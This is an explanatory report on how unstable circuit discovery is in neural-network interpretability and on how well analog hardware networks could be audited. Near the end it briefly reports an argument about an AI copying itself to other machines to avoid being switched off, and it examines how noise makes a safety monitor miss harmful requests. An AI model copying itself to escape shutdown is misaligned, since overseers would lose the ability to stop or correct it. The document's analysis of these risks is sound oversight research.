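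Circuits found with different settings could have even less in common. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. They shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. On name-choosing, two circuits of six and nine connections shared just one.

Many of these circuits explain little of what the model does. On name-choosing, five of the seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, and all five had a circuit error of 0.69. This would happen if they were all too small to affect the output much. In the ordinary Llama, a circuit with 448 connections still had an error of 0.59. Low overlap between such circuits is better evidence that thousands of weak connections are hard to rank than that a behaviour has competing explanations.

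Some connections recurred when Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for the Greater-Than task on GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits. Half of those 464 were in fewer than 10% of the circuits, but the most common one was in 91.5%.

They also added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of the prompt when they enter the model. This did not test weight noise, because the model's weights stayed the same. The noisy embeddings served as the corrupted input in step 1, so at larger amplitudes the method looked for connections that carry a large change in the input rather than a slight one. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap was most erratic at about 0.2. The result shows that a circuit depends on the chosen corruption, but it gives no estimate of how an analog chip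 would affect a circuit.

The circuit found can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied EAP-IG and another fast scoring method, RelP, to six tasks in five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

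### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 draw nearly opposite lessons from this variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts who chose different but defensible settings would submit the same explanation.

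Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task, varying the scoring objective, the replacement activations, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the cut-off, the prompt wording and the random sample. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

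Two randomly selected combinations of method choices led to different statements about the circuit 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which applied to 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is in a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it is in a small circuit in the late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 0.04. Standardising the metric, the most influential single choice, reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

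Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size, both with each other and with random sets of connections of that size.

| How often two statements differ | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal sizes | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal sizes, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

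Discovered circuits are more stable than random circuits of the same size. At every size up to 200 connections, their statements differed less often. Random circuits look more stable when all sizes are pooled, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and so always yields the same statement. The average overlap between discovered circuits is 0.14, about 45 times what chance would give for two circuits of 200 connections. The search does find something in the network, but more than a quarter of pairs of equal-sized discovered circuits yield different statements about where it is.

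In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed and varied the words in the prompts. The task was to copy a random sequence, as an induction circuit does. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on five Pythia models. This gave 75 circuits, each of which beat all 100 random circuits of the same size on its task.

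In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits was unrelated to the words. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, which made them look specialised, but repeated searches within one band had an overlap of only 0.39.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found for only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. The additions raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits gained over the shared connections. The connections found in only one condition were mostly accidents of the search, since just 1% of them recurred in all three runs.

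The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also checked that their procedure could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from earlier text or recall a memorised answer, with the first token of the prompt determining which rule applied. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

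Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, because they don't get the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples about whether the answer was right or wrong, which sounds fairly high. But circuits with unrelated mistakes also agree part of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

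Mahale reports a kappa of 0.015, which implies that chance alone would produce 59.7% agreement.

The same correction weakens Makou and colleagues' evidence. They report that in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, and individual circuits were right on 88 to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. Chance therefore accounts for nearly the whole reported range, and the two studies' findings largely agree on this point.

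The two studies differ more in how well their circuits work. Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, again excluding the smallest model. The accuracy of Mahale's circuits rose with model size from 51% to 95%, and a third of them had only 10 connections. If an answer counts as right whenever the correct name outscores the wrong one, 51% is about what guessing would achieve. Two circuits that guess will disagree about individual examples, so their disagreement isn't evidence of two mechanisms.

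Mahale's selection rule accepted such circuits. More than half of the 7,561 circuits qualified through a metric called comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. A circuit can be necessary in this sense without being able to do the task alone.

The studies therefore mostly disagree about when two circuits count as the same. Makou and colleagues treat circuits as equivalent if either can perform the other's function, while Mahale treats them as different if an analyst would describe them differently. Both can be right about the same network, because interchangeable routes may run through different layers. A direct test would take the circuits from Mahale's grid that can do the task alone and measure how well their connections substitute for one another.

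The test in step 5 can hide the problem, because some researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the connections shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 on their own. Keeping every outgoing connection raised this by 0.85, so an analyst who used only that test would conclude that a very incomplete circuit was nearly perfect.

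### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

More prompts and exact scores would reduce the noise in a search, but the search might still have no single right answer. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data can't determine it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

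Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if only those above 0.7 do. There is no reason in the neuron itself to prefer either cut-off. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent descriptions in total, an average of 535.8 each.

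The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has several correct formulas, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network, with perfect matches for both. A placement counted as perfect only if it still predicted the output correctly after they replaced the neurons' activations with ones from other inputs.

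When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate how many truly different explanations there are, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Their network also has just two binary inputs, so there are only four cases to get right. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which could rule out many candidate explanations, but it also has far more components, which could add more. No one can enumerate its circuits to see which effect is larger.

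Real searches show signs of the same problem. In their later study of circuit variance, Méloux and colleagues searched for a verb agreement circuit in GPT-2 small and found one with a single connection and a circuit error of 0.06. With another setting, they found a circuit of 21 connections that did not include that one and had an error of 0.05. When such different circuits score almost equally well, an analyst can't use the score to determine which one the model relies on.

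### What a certified circuit guarantees

One remedy is to keep only the components that a search finds reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 smaller data sets by deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share.
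4. Otherwise, leave the component undecided and out of the circuit.

Suppose someone changes one example in the original data. Every smaller data set from which that example is missing is one that the original data could have produced equally well. The change can therefore affect at most a share $1-p$ of the votes. All of $r$ changed examples are missing with probability $p^r$, so $r$ changes can affect at most a share $1-p^r$. A component that began with more than a share $\tau$ of the votes keeps a majority if $\tau - (1-p^r) \ge 0.5$, or

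$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

With the usual settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. More examples can be deleted from large data sets, and Anani and colleagues reached guarantees for up to 59 changes. The shares are estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

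Anani and colleagues state that a certified component's status stays the same after any permitted change. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim, that the majority vote stays the same. Suppose a search includes a component unless one particular image is in the data. Without the image, the component gets every vote. Adding the image puts it in 40% of the smaller data sets and lowers the component's share to 60%. That is still a majority, but it fails the 95% rule, so the component would become undecided.

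The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the search method or the corrupted prompts, or noise in the network's weights. The voting scheme could run on many noisy copies of the weights instead of samples of the data, which would be more relevant to analog hardware.

The guarantee also does not mean that the circuit explains the network. Anani and colleagues present better accuracy as separate evidence for this. On ImageNet photographs, their certified circuits for individual classes averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%, so the circuits are not a faithful account of what the model does.

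The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing. On the original kind of prompts, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones and had 38 to 75% fewer connections.

### Why stability is not enough

A search that always returned the same list of components, regardless of the network, would pass every stability test in this section. It would also be certified as stable under any number of changes to the data.

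Less extreme cases occur in practice. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement met this threshold, with a perfect 1.00. There, the standard setting found a single connection and another setting found 21 different ones.

Li and Subramani found circuits that were stable but not specific to their task. At the level of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, a task's EAP-IG circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for each individual prompt. Yet removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of feed-forward blocks that the model needs for almost everything.

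A finding can even be stable because it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps like those in *NoiseGrad* on image-recognition networks. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Some methods' maps changed as they should, but others, including those from the popular method guided backpropagation, barely changed even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

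Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, then used an automated system to describe the features and score the descriptions. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, so a feature's clear meaning is weak evidence that the model learned it.

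One reason could be that text itself has structure. Even an untrained model receives a different vector for each token and carries it through its layers, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to the word "bridge". Such a feature is present in the activations but isn't a result of training.

These failures suggest two tests of whether a finding depends mainly on the learned weights, rather than on the network's design, the data or the analyst's choices. The finding should persist under changes that leave the network's behaviour nearly the same, such as resampled prompts, a new SAE seed or slight weight noise. It should also disappear when random values replace the learned weights.

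| | Disappears with random weights | Remains with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persists under small changes | May describe something the network learned | Comes from the design, the data or the method |
| Does not persist | May be one of several equally good descriptions | Probably noise |

The random weights should have the same typical size as the learned ones in each layer. Otherwise, a finding might disappear only because the activations became much larger or smaller.

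A circuit search that keeps the highest-scoring connections returns a circuit for any network, including a random one. In a random network, though, the circuit's advantage over random sets of connections of the same size should disappear. Mahale and Makou and colleagues compared discovered and random circuits in a trained network, which is a weaker check because the learned weights are still in place.

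For SAE features, the two tests work best together. Heap and colleagues could not distinguish trained models from random ones by how interpretable their features were, but Gerasimov and colleagues could distinguish them by how persistent the features were across SAE seeds.

A finding that passes both tests can still be wrong. The output scores of the card-shuffling networks would probably pass both, but they fitted the matrix and coset explanations equally well.

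## How much would imprecise readout matter for a network tied to its hardware?

An analyst can read a digital model's exact weights from a file. If a network learns on an analog device, its weights exist only as physical quantities in that device, so the analyst has to measure them, and the measurements are imprecise. The experiments on rounding and retraining give some idea of how well an explanation of the network could survive those measurement errors.

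### Learning that dies with the device

Digital processors are precise enough that the same program gives the same results on all of them. This precision takes energy, but it lets a trained model outlast any particular machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton considers giving up this precision in computers that learn. Each device could then use very low-power analog components and exploit its own peculiarities, with a learning algorithm that doesn't need a good model of them. The learned weights would be useless on any other device. Hinton calls such computation mortal, because "when the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge."

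A younger device could acquire the knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. Digital copies of a model can learn from different data and average their weight changes. Hinton makes the same argument in a lecture abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (*Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). In both texts he concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, so he isn't predicting that mortal computers will replace digital ones.

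In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) simulated a small analog circuit, with about 600 transistors, that sorts iris flowers into three species. They trained weights in software and copied them into circuits whose transistors differed slightly. With differences of 1.3 millivolts, about what they expect for these transistors, the circuits classified 93% of the test flowers correctly. With 5 millivolts, the median fell to 77% and the worst circuit scored 53%. They then trained the four worst circuits further, using only signals measured on the circuits themselves, which raised the circuits' accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%. Weights that compensate for one circuit's flaws would probably work poorly in another circuit.

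In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) apply the term "mortal computation" to analog chips more generally. They argue that a model needs at least some fine-tuning on the specific system that will run it. This is too strong for some language models. Networks depend on their hardware to different degrees, and Büchel and colleagues' retrained Phi-3-mini kept most of its accuracy on ten simulated chips without separate training for each.

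### Is reading the weights just engineering?

The opposing view is that the weights of such a network would be inconvenient to copy, but engineers could copy them with ordinary work. They could add connections that record the activations between groups of layers. Then they could change one input at a time, see how the nearest recorded activations respond, and work out the weights group by group. They could also train a digital network to reproduce the recorded activations as well as the final outputs.

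In the kind of grid that analog language-model chips use, applying a voltage to a single row reads one weight from every column. Reading an array of 1,024 rows therefore takes 1,024 inputs. If each input takes a microsecond, 100 complete readings take about a tenth of a second. Other designs would be harder to read because every weight needs a route to a converter, and the extra wiring would take up space and energy that the analog design is meant to save.

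If this view is right, it supports a reassuring argument with three premises:

1. The error in reading the weights is small.
2. Explanations tolerate errors of that size.
3. The parts of an explanation that survive are the parts an overseer needs.

An overseer here means anyone responsible for checking that the network is safe to use. How well the argument works depends on which of three tasks the overseer is trying to do.

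| Task | Main obstacles | Does repeating the measurement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret a digital copy built from measured weights | Errors in the weights, and physics missing from the copy | Only with random errors |
| Record activations on the running device | Noise, and too few places to record | Yes, if the device can repeat the input |
| Apply an explanation of one device to another | The devices may have learned different things | No |

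### How small can the readout error be?

Suppose each reading of a weight has a random error of 15%, and the errors of separate readings are independent. The average of $n$ readings then has an error of

$$\sigma_n = \frac{15\%}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The error is 3% after 25 readings and 1.5% after 100. On the rounding scale, these errors correspond roughly to 7 and 8 bits, at which 81% and 99% of Gemma's features survived in Duan's experiment. Each further bit takes four times as many readings.

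Programming noise is not part of readout error if the analyst measures the device itself. If a chip was meant to hold a weight of 0.50 but holds 0.56, a reading of 0.56 is correct. The difference misleads only an analyst who relies on the file of intended weights, and a network trained on the device has no such file.

*Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error. In its language-model experiments, the transistors in each network have fixed differences of about 10 millivolts, and every voltage measurement has fresh noise of 2.25 millivolts. Averaging 25 measurements would reduce that noise to 0.45 millivolts, so an analyst with equally good instruments could measure the differences between transistors.

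Averaging works less well when the errors are correlated, for example because a slow fluctuation lasts through several readings. If every pair of readings has a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average is

$$\sigma_n = 15\% \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the errors in different readings have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging 100 readings leaves an error of 5.0%, instead of 1.5% with independent errors, and no number of readings can reduce it below 4.7%.

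Spacing the readings further apart may reduce the correlation, but it also allows more drift. If a weight falls steadily by 4% during the 100 readings, their average is 2% above its final value. Fitting a straight line through the readings removes this bias but doubles the random error in the final value from 1.5% to 3%.

Averaging repeated readings doesn't reduce systematic errors. An instrument that always reads 5% too high will still do so after a million readings. Engineers can correct an error that all the weights share by measuring a known reference, but errors that differ from weight to weight need separate corrections. Rounding in the converter can also produce the same error every time. Without noise, a weight that lies 3.3 steps up the converter's scale always gives a reading of 3. A little noise helps because some readings then come out as 4, which moves the average towards 3.3.

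### When the weights keep moving

The weights may also change between readings because the device is still learning. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, built a network of transistors that adjust their own conductances and trained it alternately on two tasks. Its weights kept moving in a loop, whereas an ideal network would have settled on values that solve both tasks. A smaller version also looped, even when it started from values that solved both. The loops were smooth and repeatable, which ruled out random noise as the cause.

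Dillavou and colleagues traced the loops to a small constant bias in the adjustments. Near a solution, the displacement $x$ in a given direction follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -mx + b,$$

where $b$ is the bias and $m$ is how strongly training corrects errors in that direction. If $m$ is positive, the displacement settles at $b/m$. But many settings can give the same answer, and along the line that joins them $m$ is zero, so the displacement grows as $bt$ until it reaches a physical limit. With a bias of 0.1 volts per second, the displacement would stop at 0.01 volts in a direction where $m$ is 10 per second, but reach 1 volt after ten seconds where $m$ is zero.

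An analyst's measurements could therefore go out of date while the device still performs its current task correctly. The network also got worse at the other task as it drifted, which someone who tested only the current task would miss. Dillavou and colleagues greatly reduced the problem with a different training method, and an operator could also stop the learning before taking measurements.

### Would explanations tolerate the remaining error?

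Most features tolerate small rounding errors in digital models, but no published experiment seems to have tested features or circuits in a network trained on an analog device.

Such a network may be more tolerant of imprecise readout, because it learned to give good answers even though read noise disturbs its weights each time it uses them. If the noise is the same during measurement as during normal use, reading every weight once gives a digital copy with errors of the size that the device already tolerates. More readings should bring the copy closer to the device's typical behaviour.

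The comparison is inexact because the device gets new errors each time, while the copy built from a single reading has the same errors for every token. Errors that partly cancel over a long answer on the device could add up in the copy.

The argument also covers only random errors. In Jin and Chaffey's circuit, currents depend exponentially on voltages, so an offset of 3 millivolts changes a transistor's current by about 8%, and 5 millivolts by about 14%. An analyst could read the circuit's 6-bit weight codes without error. But if the analyst simulated a retrained circuit using its codes and perfectly matched transistors, the simulated network would differ from the one in the circuit. Measuring how much each cell amplifies its input would let the analyst correct part of the difference.

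A digital copy is still the easiest version to study, because the analyst can repeat any run exactly and ablate any component. Before relying on the copy, the analyst should compare its activations with the device's on the same inputs. Comparing only the outputs is a weaker check, since two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations.

### Recording activations on the running device

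An analyst can avoid measuring the weights by recording activations directly and training an SAE on them. This is feasible on chips that convert each array's output to digital form. But Ulmann and colleagues say the conversion can take more energy and space than the analog computation, and that an ideal analog accelerator would convert only the network's final output. They also describe a design for attention that avoids conversion between its two main multiplications. Compared with graphics processors, it cuts energy use by up to four orders of magnitude and delay by up to two. Designers therefore have good reasons to remove the conversions an overseer would want to use for recording activations.

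Connections that operate only during an audit would use less energy but would still take up space. Ablation and patching also require the analyst to write chosen values back into the device, so reading activations would not be enough.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in the recordings but can leave a bias. Suppose a ReLU's input and output are both exactly 0 without noise. If the input instead has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the output is positive in about half the runs and averages about 0.4 over all of them. More runs will not bring this average to 0. The average correctly describes the noisy device, but it is not the activation of a noise-free network.

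Repeating a prompt also does little to show what the device did on one occasion. If it gave a harmful answer yesterday, running the same prompt 100 times today shows how it tends to respond. The noise that contributed to yesterday's answer can't be recovered unless the device recorded its activations at the time.

### Carrying an explanation to another device

More precise measurements cannot make an explanation of one device true of another. What matters is how the second device got its weights.

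If engineers write the same weights to both chips, the chips differ mainly by programming noise, and the results for rounded weights are a reasonable guide. Fine-tuning each chip separately after that resembles repeated fine-tuning from a shared base. Two of Chen, Le and colleagues' digital fine-tuning runs shared about 70% of their changes, so much of an explanation might carry over from one chip to the other.

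Devices that learn from scratch are subject to all the variation of retraining as well as noise. Attention heads are hard to match even between digital models trained from different seeds, especially in the middle layers, and each analog device would also adapt to its own flaws. A description of the algorithm is therefore more likely to transfer between devices than a list of components.

Hinton's method of teaching by mimicry may not help much, because it trains the new device to match only the old one's outputs. Training it to match recorded activations too would probably make the two devices more alike, if activations can be recorded on both. In either case, the analyst would need to rerun the tests that identified each component.

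### Does the overseer get what they need?

Even if the measurements are accurate and most features survive, whether that is enough depends on what the overseer wants to know. In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of explanation. An information-processing explanation identifies the exact states that led to an output. They think this is harder for analog AI, because noise makes its states difficult to determine and its runs difficult to repeat. A systemic explanation describes what the modules do and how they work together. They suggest that future analog systems modelled on the brain could be easier to explain in this way than digital networks, because they would be more modular.

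The suggestion is speculative, and analog hardware alone doesn't make a network modular. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, see little reason for networks on analog electronics to be much more localised than those on graphics processors. They also describe a digital training method that makes small networks more modular by penalising connections. Bozenhard co-wrote both papers, so they don't independently support the concern about noise.

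A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold can fail even when the feature it tracks counts as surviving. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4.5 on harmful requests and 3.5 on the most similar harmless ones, and the alarm threshold is 4. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would make the monitor miss 16% of the harmful requests and flag 16% of those harmless ones. If the feature's strength has a standard deviation of 2 over ordinary text, its correlation with the noise-free version is still 0.97, well above Duan's cut-off. Averaging four runs would cut both error rates to about 2%, but the device would have to process every request four times.

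Ruling out a rare dangerous behaviour is harder still. In Duan's experiment, features with weak signals failed first, and an SAE may miss a rare feature even when the weights are exact. A high survival rate therefore gives such an overseer little assurance about the features most worth finding.

Imprecision might still have a safety benefit. Kiener and colleagues argue that an analog AI would find it much harder to copy itself to other machines to avoid being switched off. This conflicts with the reassuring argument, because a readout precise enough for a faithful digital copy would also make copying easier. The conflict is only partial, because an overseer may have physical access and laboratory equipment that the AI lacks. But mimicry needs only the device's outputs, so difficult readout would slow copying but not prevent it.

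Kiener and colleagues conclude that analog AI is safer when the main concern is that dangerous capabilities could emerge, and that digital AI is better when a system must reliably follow particular rules. For high-risk uses of analog AI, they recommend more frequent checks and recalibration, and clear limits on where it may operate.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that neuromorphic systems, which imitate aspects of the brain and may be analog or digital, are harder to freeze, replicate or inspect than current rules for auditing AI assume. It also describes their behaviour as path-dependent. An audit of such a system may need a record of its current state and recent history as well as its weights.

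### When exact weights are not enough

The most serious objection to the reassuring argument is that the weights may not determine what the device computes. Write the device's output as

$$y = f(x;\, W, q),$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ is the weights and $q$ stands for physical properties that no one has measured. Tolerance of noise means that small errors in $W$ change $y$ very little. It doesn't help an analyst whose digital copy has the wrong $q$, or leaves it out.

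Even a known effect can matter a great deal. In Dillavou and colleagues' network, the conductance of each transistor is

$$K = S\,(G - V_T - \overline{V}),$$

where $G$ is the stored voltage, $\overline{V}$ is the average voltage at the transistor's two ends, and $S$ and $V_T$ are constants, with $V_T$ about 0.7 volts. If $G$ is 1.5 volts, raising $\overline{V}$ from 0.02 to 0.43 volts, nearly the full range of the network's inputs, cuts the conductance by about half. An analyst who measured the conductance once and treated it as a fixed weight would be badly wrong, however precise the measurement. With the formula, the stored voltage is enough.

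Hinton proposes devices that learn to use properties for which no one has such a formula. An early example is the circuit in Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip and scored each candidate by its performance on the real hardware. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that the resulting circuit could distinguish a high frequency from a lower one, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Some cells were necessary even though no connections led from them to the rest of the working circuit. Thompson had the chip's complete digital configuration, with no readout error, but it didn't explain how the circuit worked.

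The relevant physics may even lie outside the device. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The evolved circuit used tracks on its circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own wave. Even a perfect description of the circuit would not have explained its output without including those computers.

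These examples show that the problem is possible, not that it is common. Both come from evolutionary searches that could rearrange a circuit's connections. A method that adjusts only the conductances in a fixed grid has fewer ways to exploit unexpected physics, but it may still find some, because training on the device reinforces whatever works there. The same feedback that let Jin and Chaffey's circuits compensate for mismatched transistors could also make a network depend on effects that no one has modelled.

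Researchers can also learn to explain physics they hadn't modelled. Ulmann and colleagues describe a chaotic oscillator with only five components that researchers found through a computer search and later explained as the interaction of two familiar kinds of circuit. It's much less clear whether anyone could do this for a network with billions of weights. The difficulty also depends on the material. Seet and colleagues expect tiny electrochemical devices to require very demanding simulations, while macroscopic mechanical computers are easy to model but far too slow.

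An analyst can detect physics missing from a digital copy by comparing the copy with the device, but only under the conditions they test. A copy of Thompson's circuit might have matched it at one temperature and failed at another. Recording activations on the device captures the effects of unknown physics at the recorded points, but doesn't explain what caused them. Engineers could reduce the risk by training a network across several chips and a range of temperatures, so that it can't depend on the peculiarities of one device, but they would lose some of the efficiency that makes Hinton's proposal attractive.
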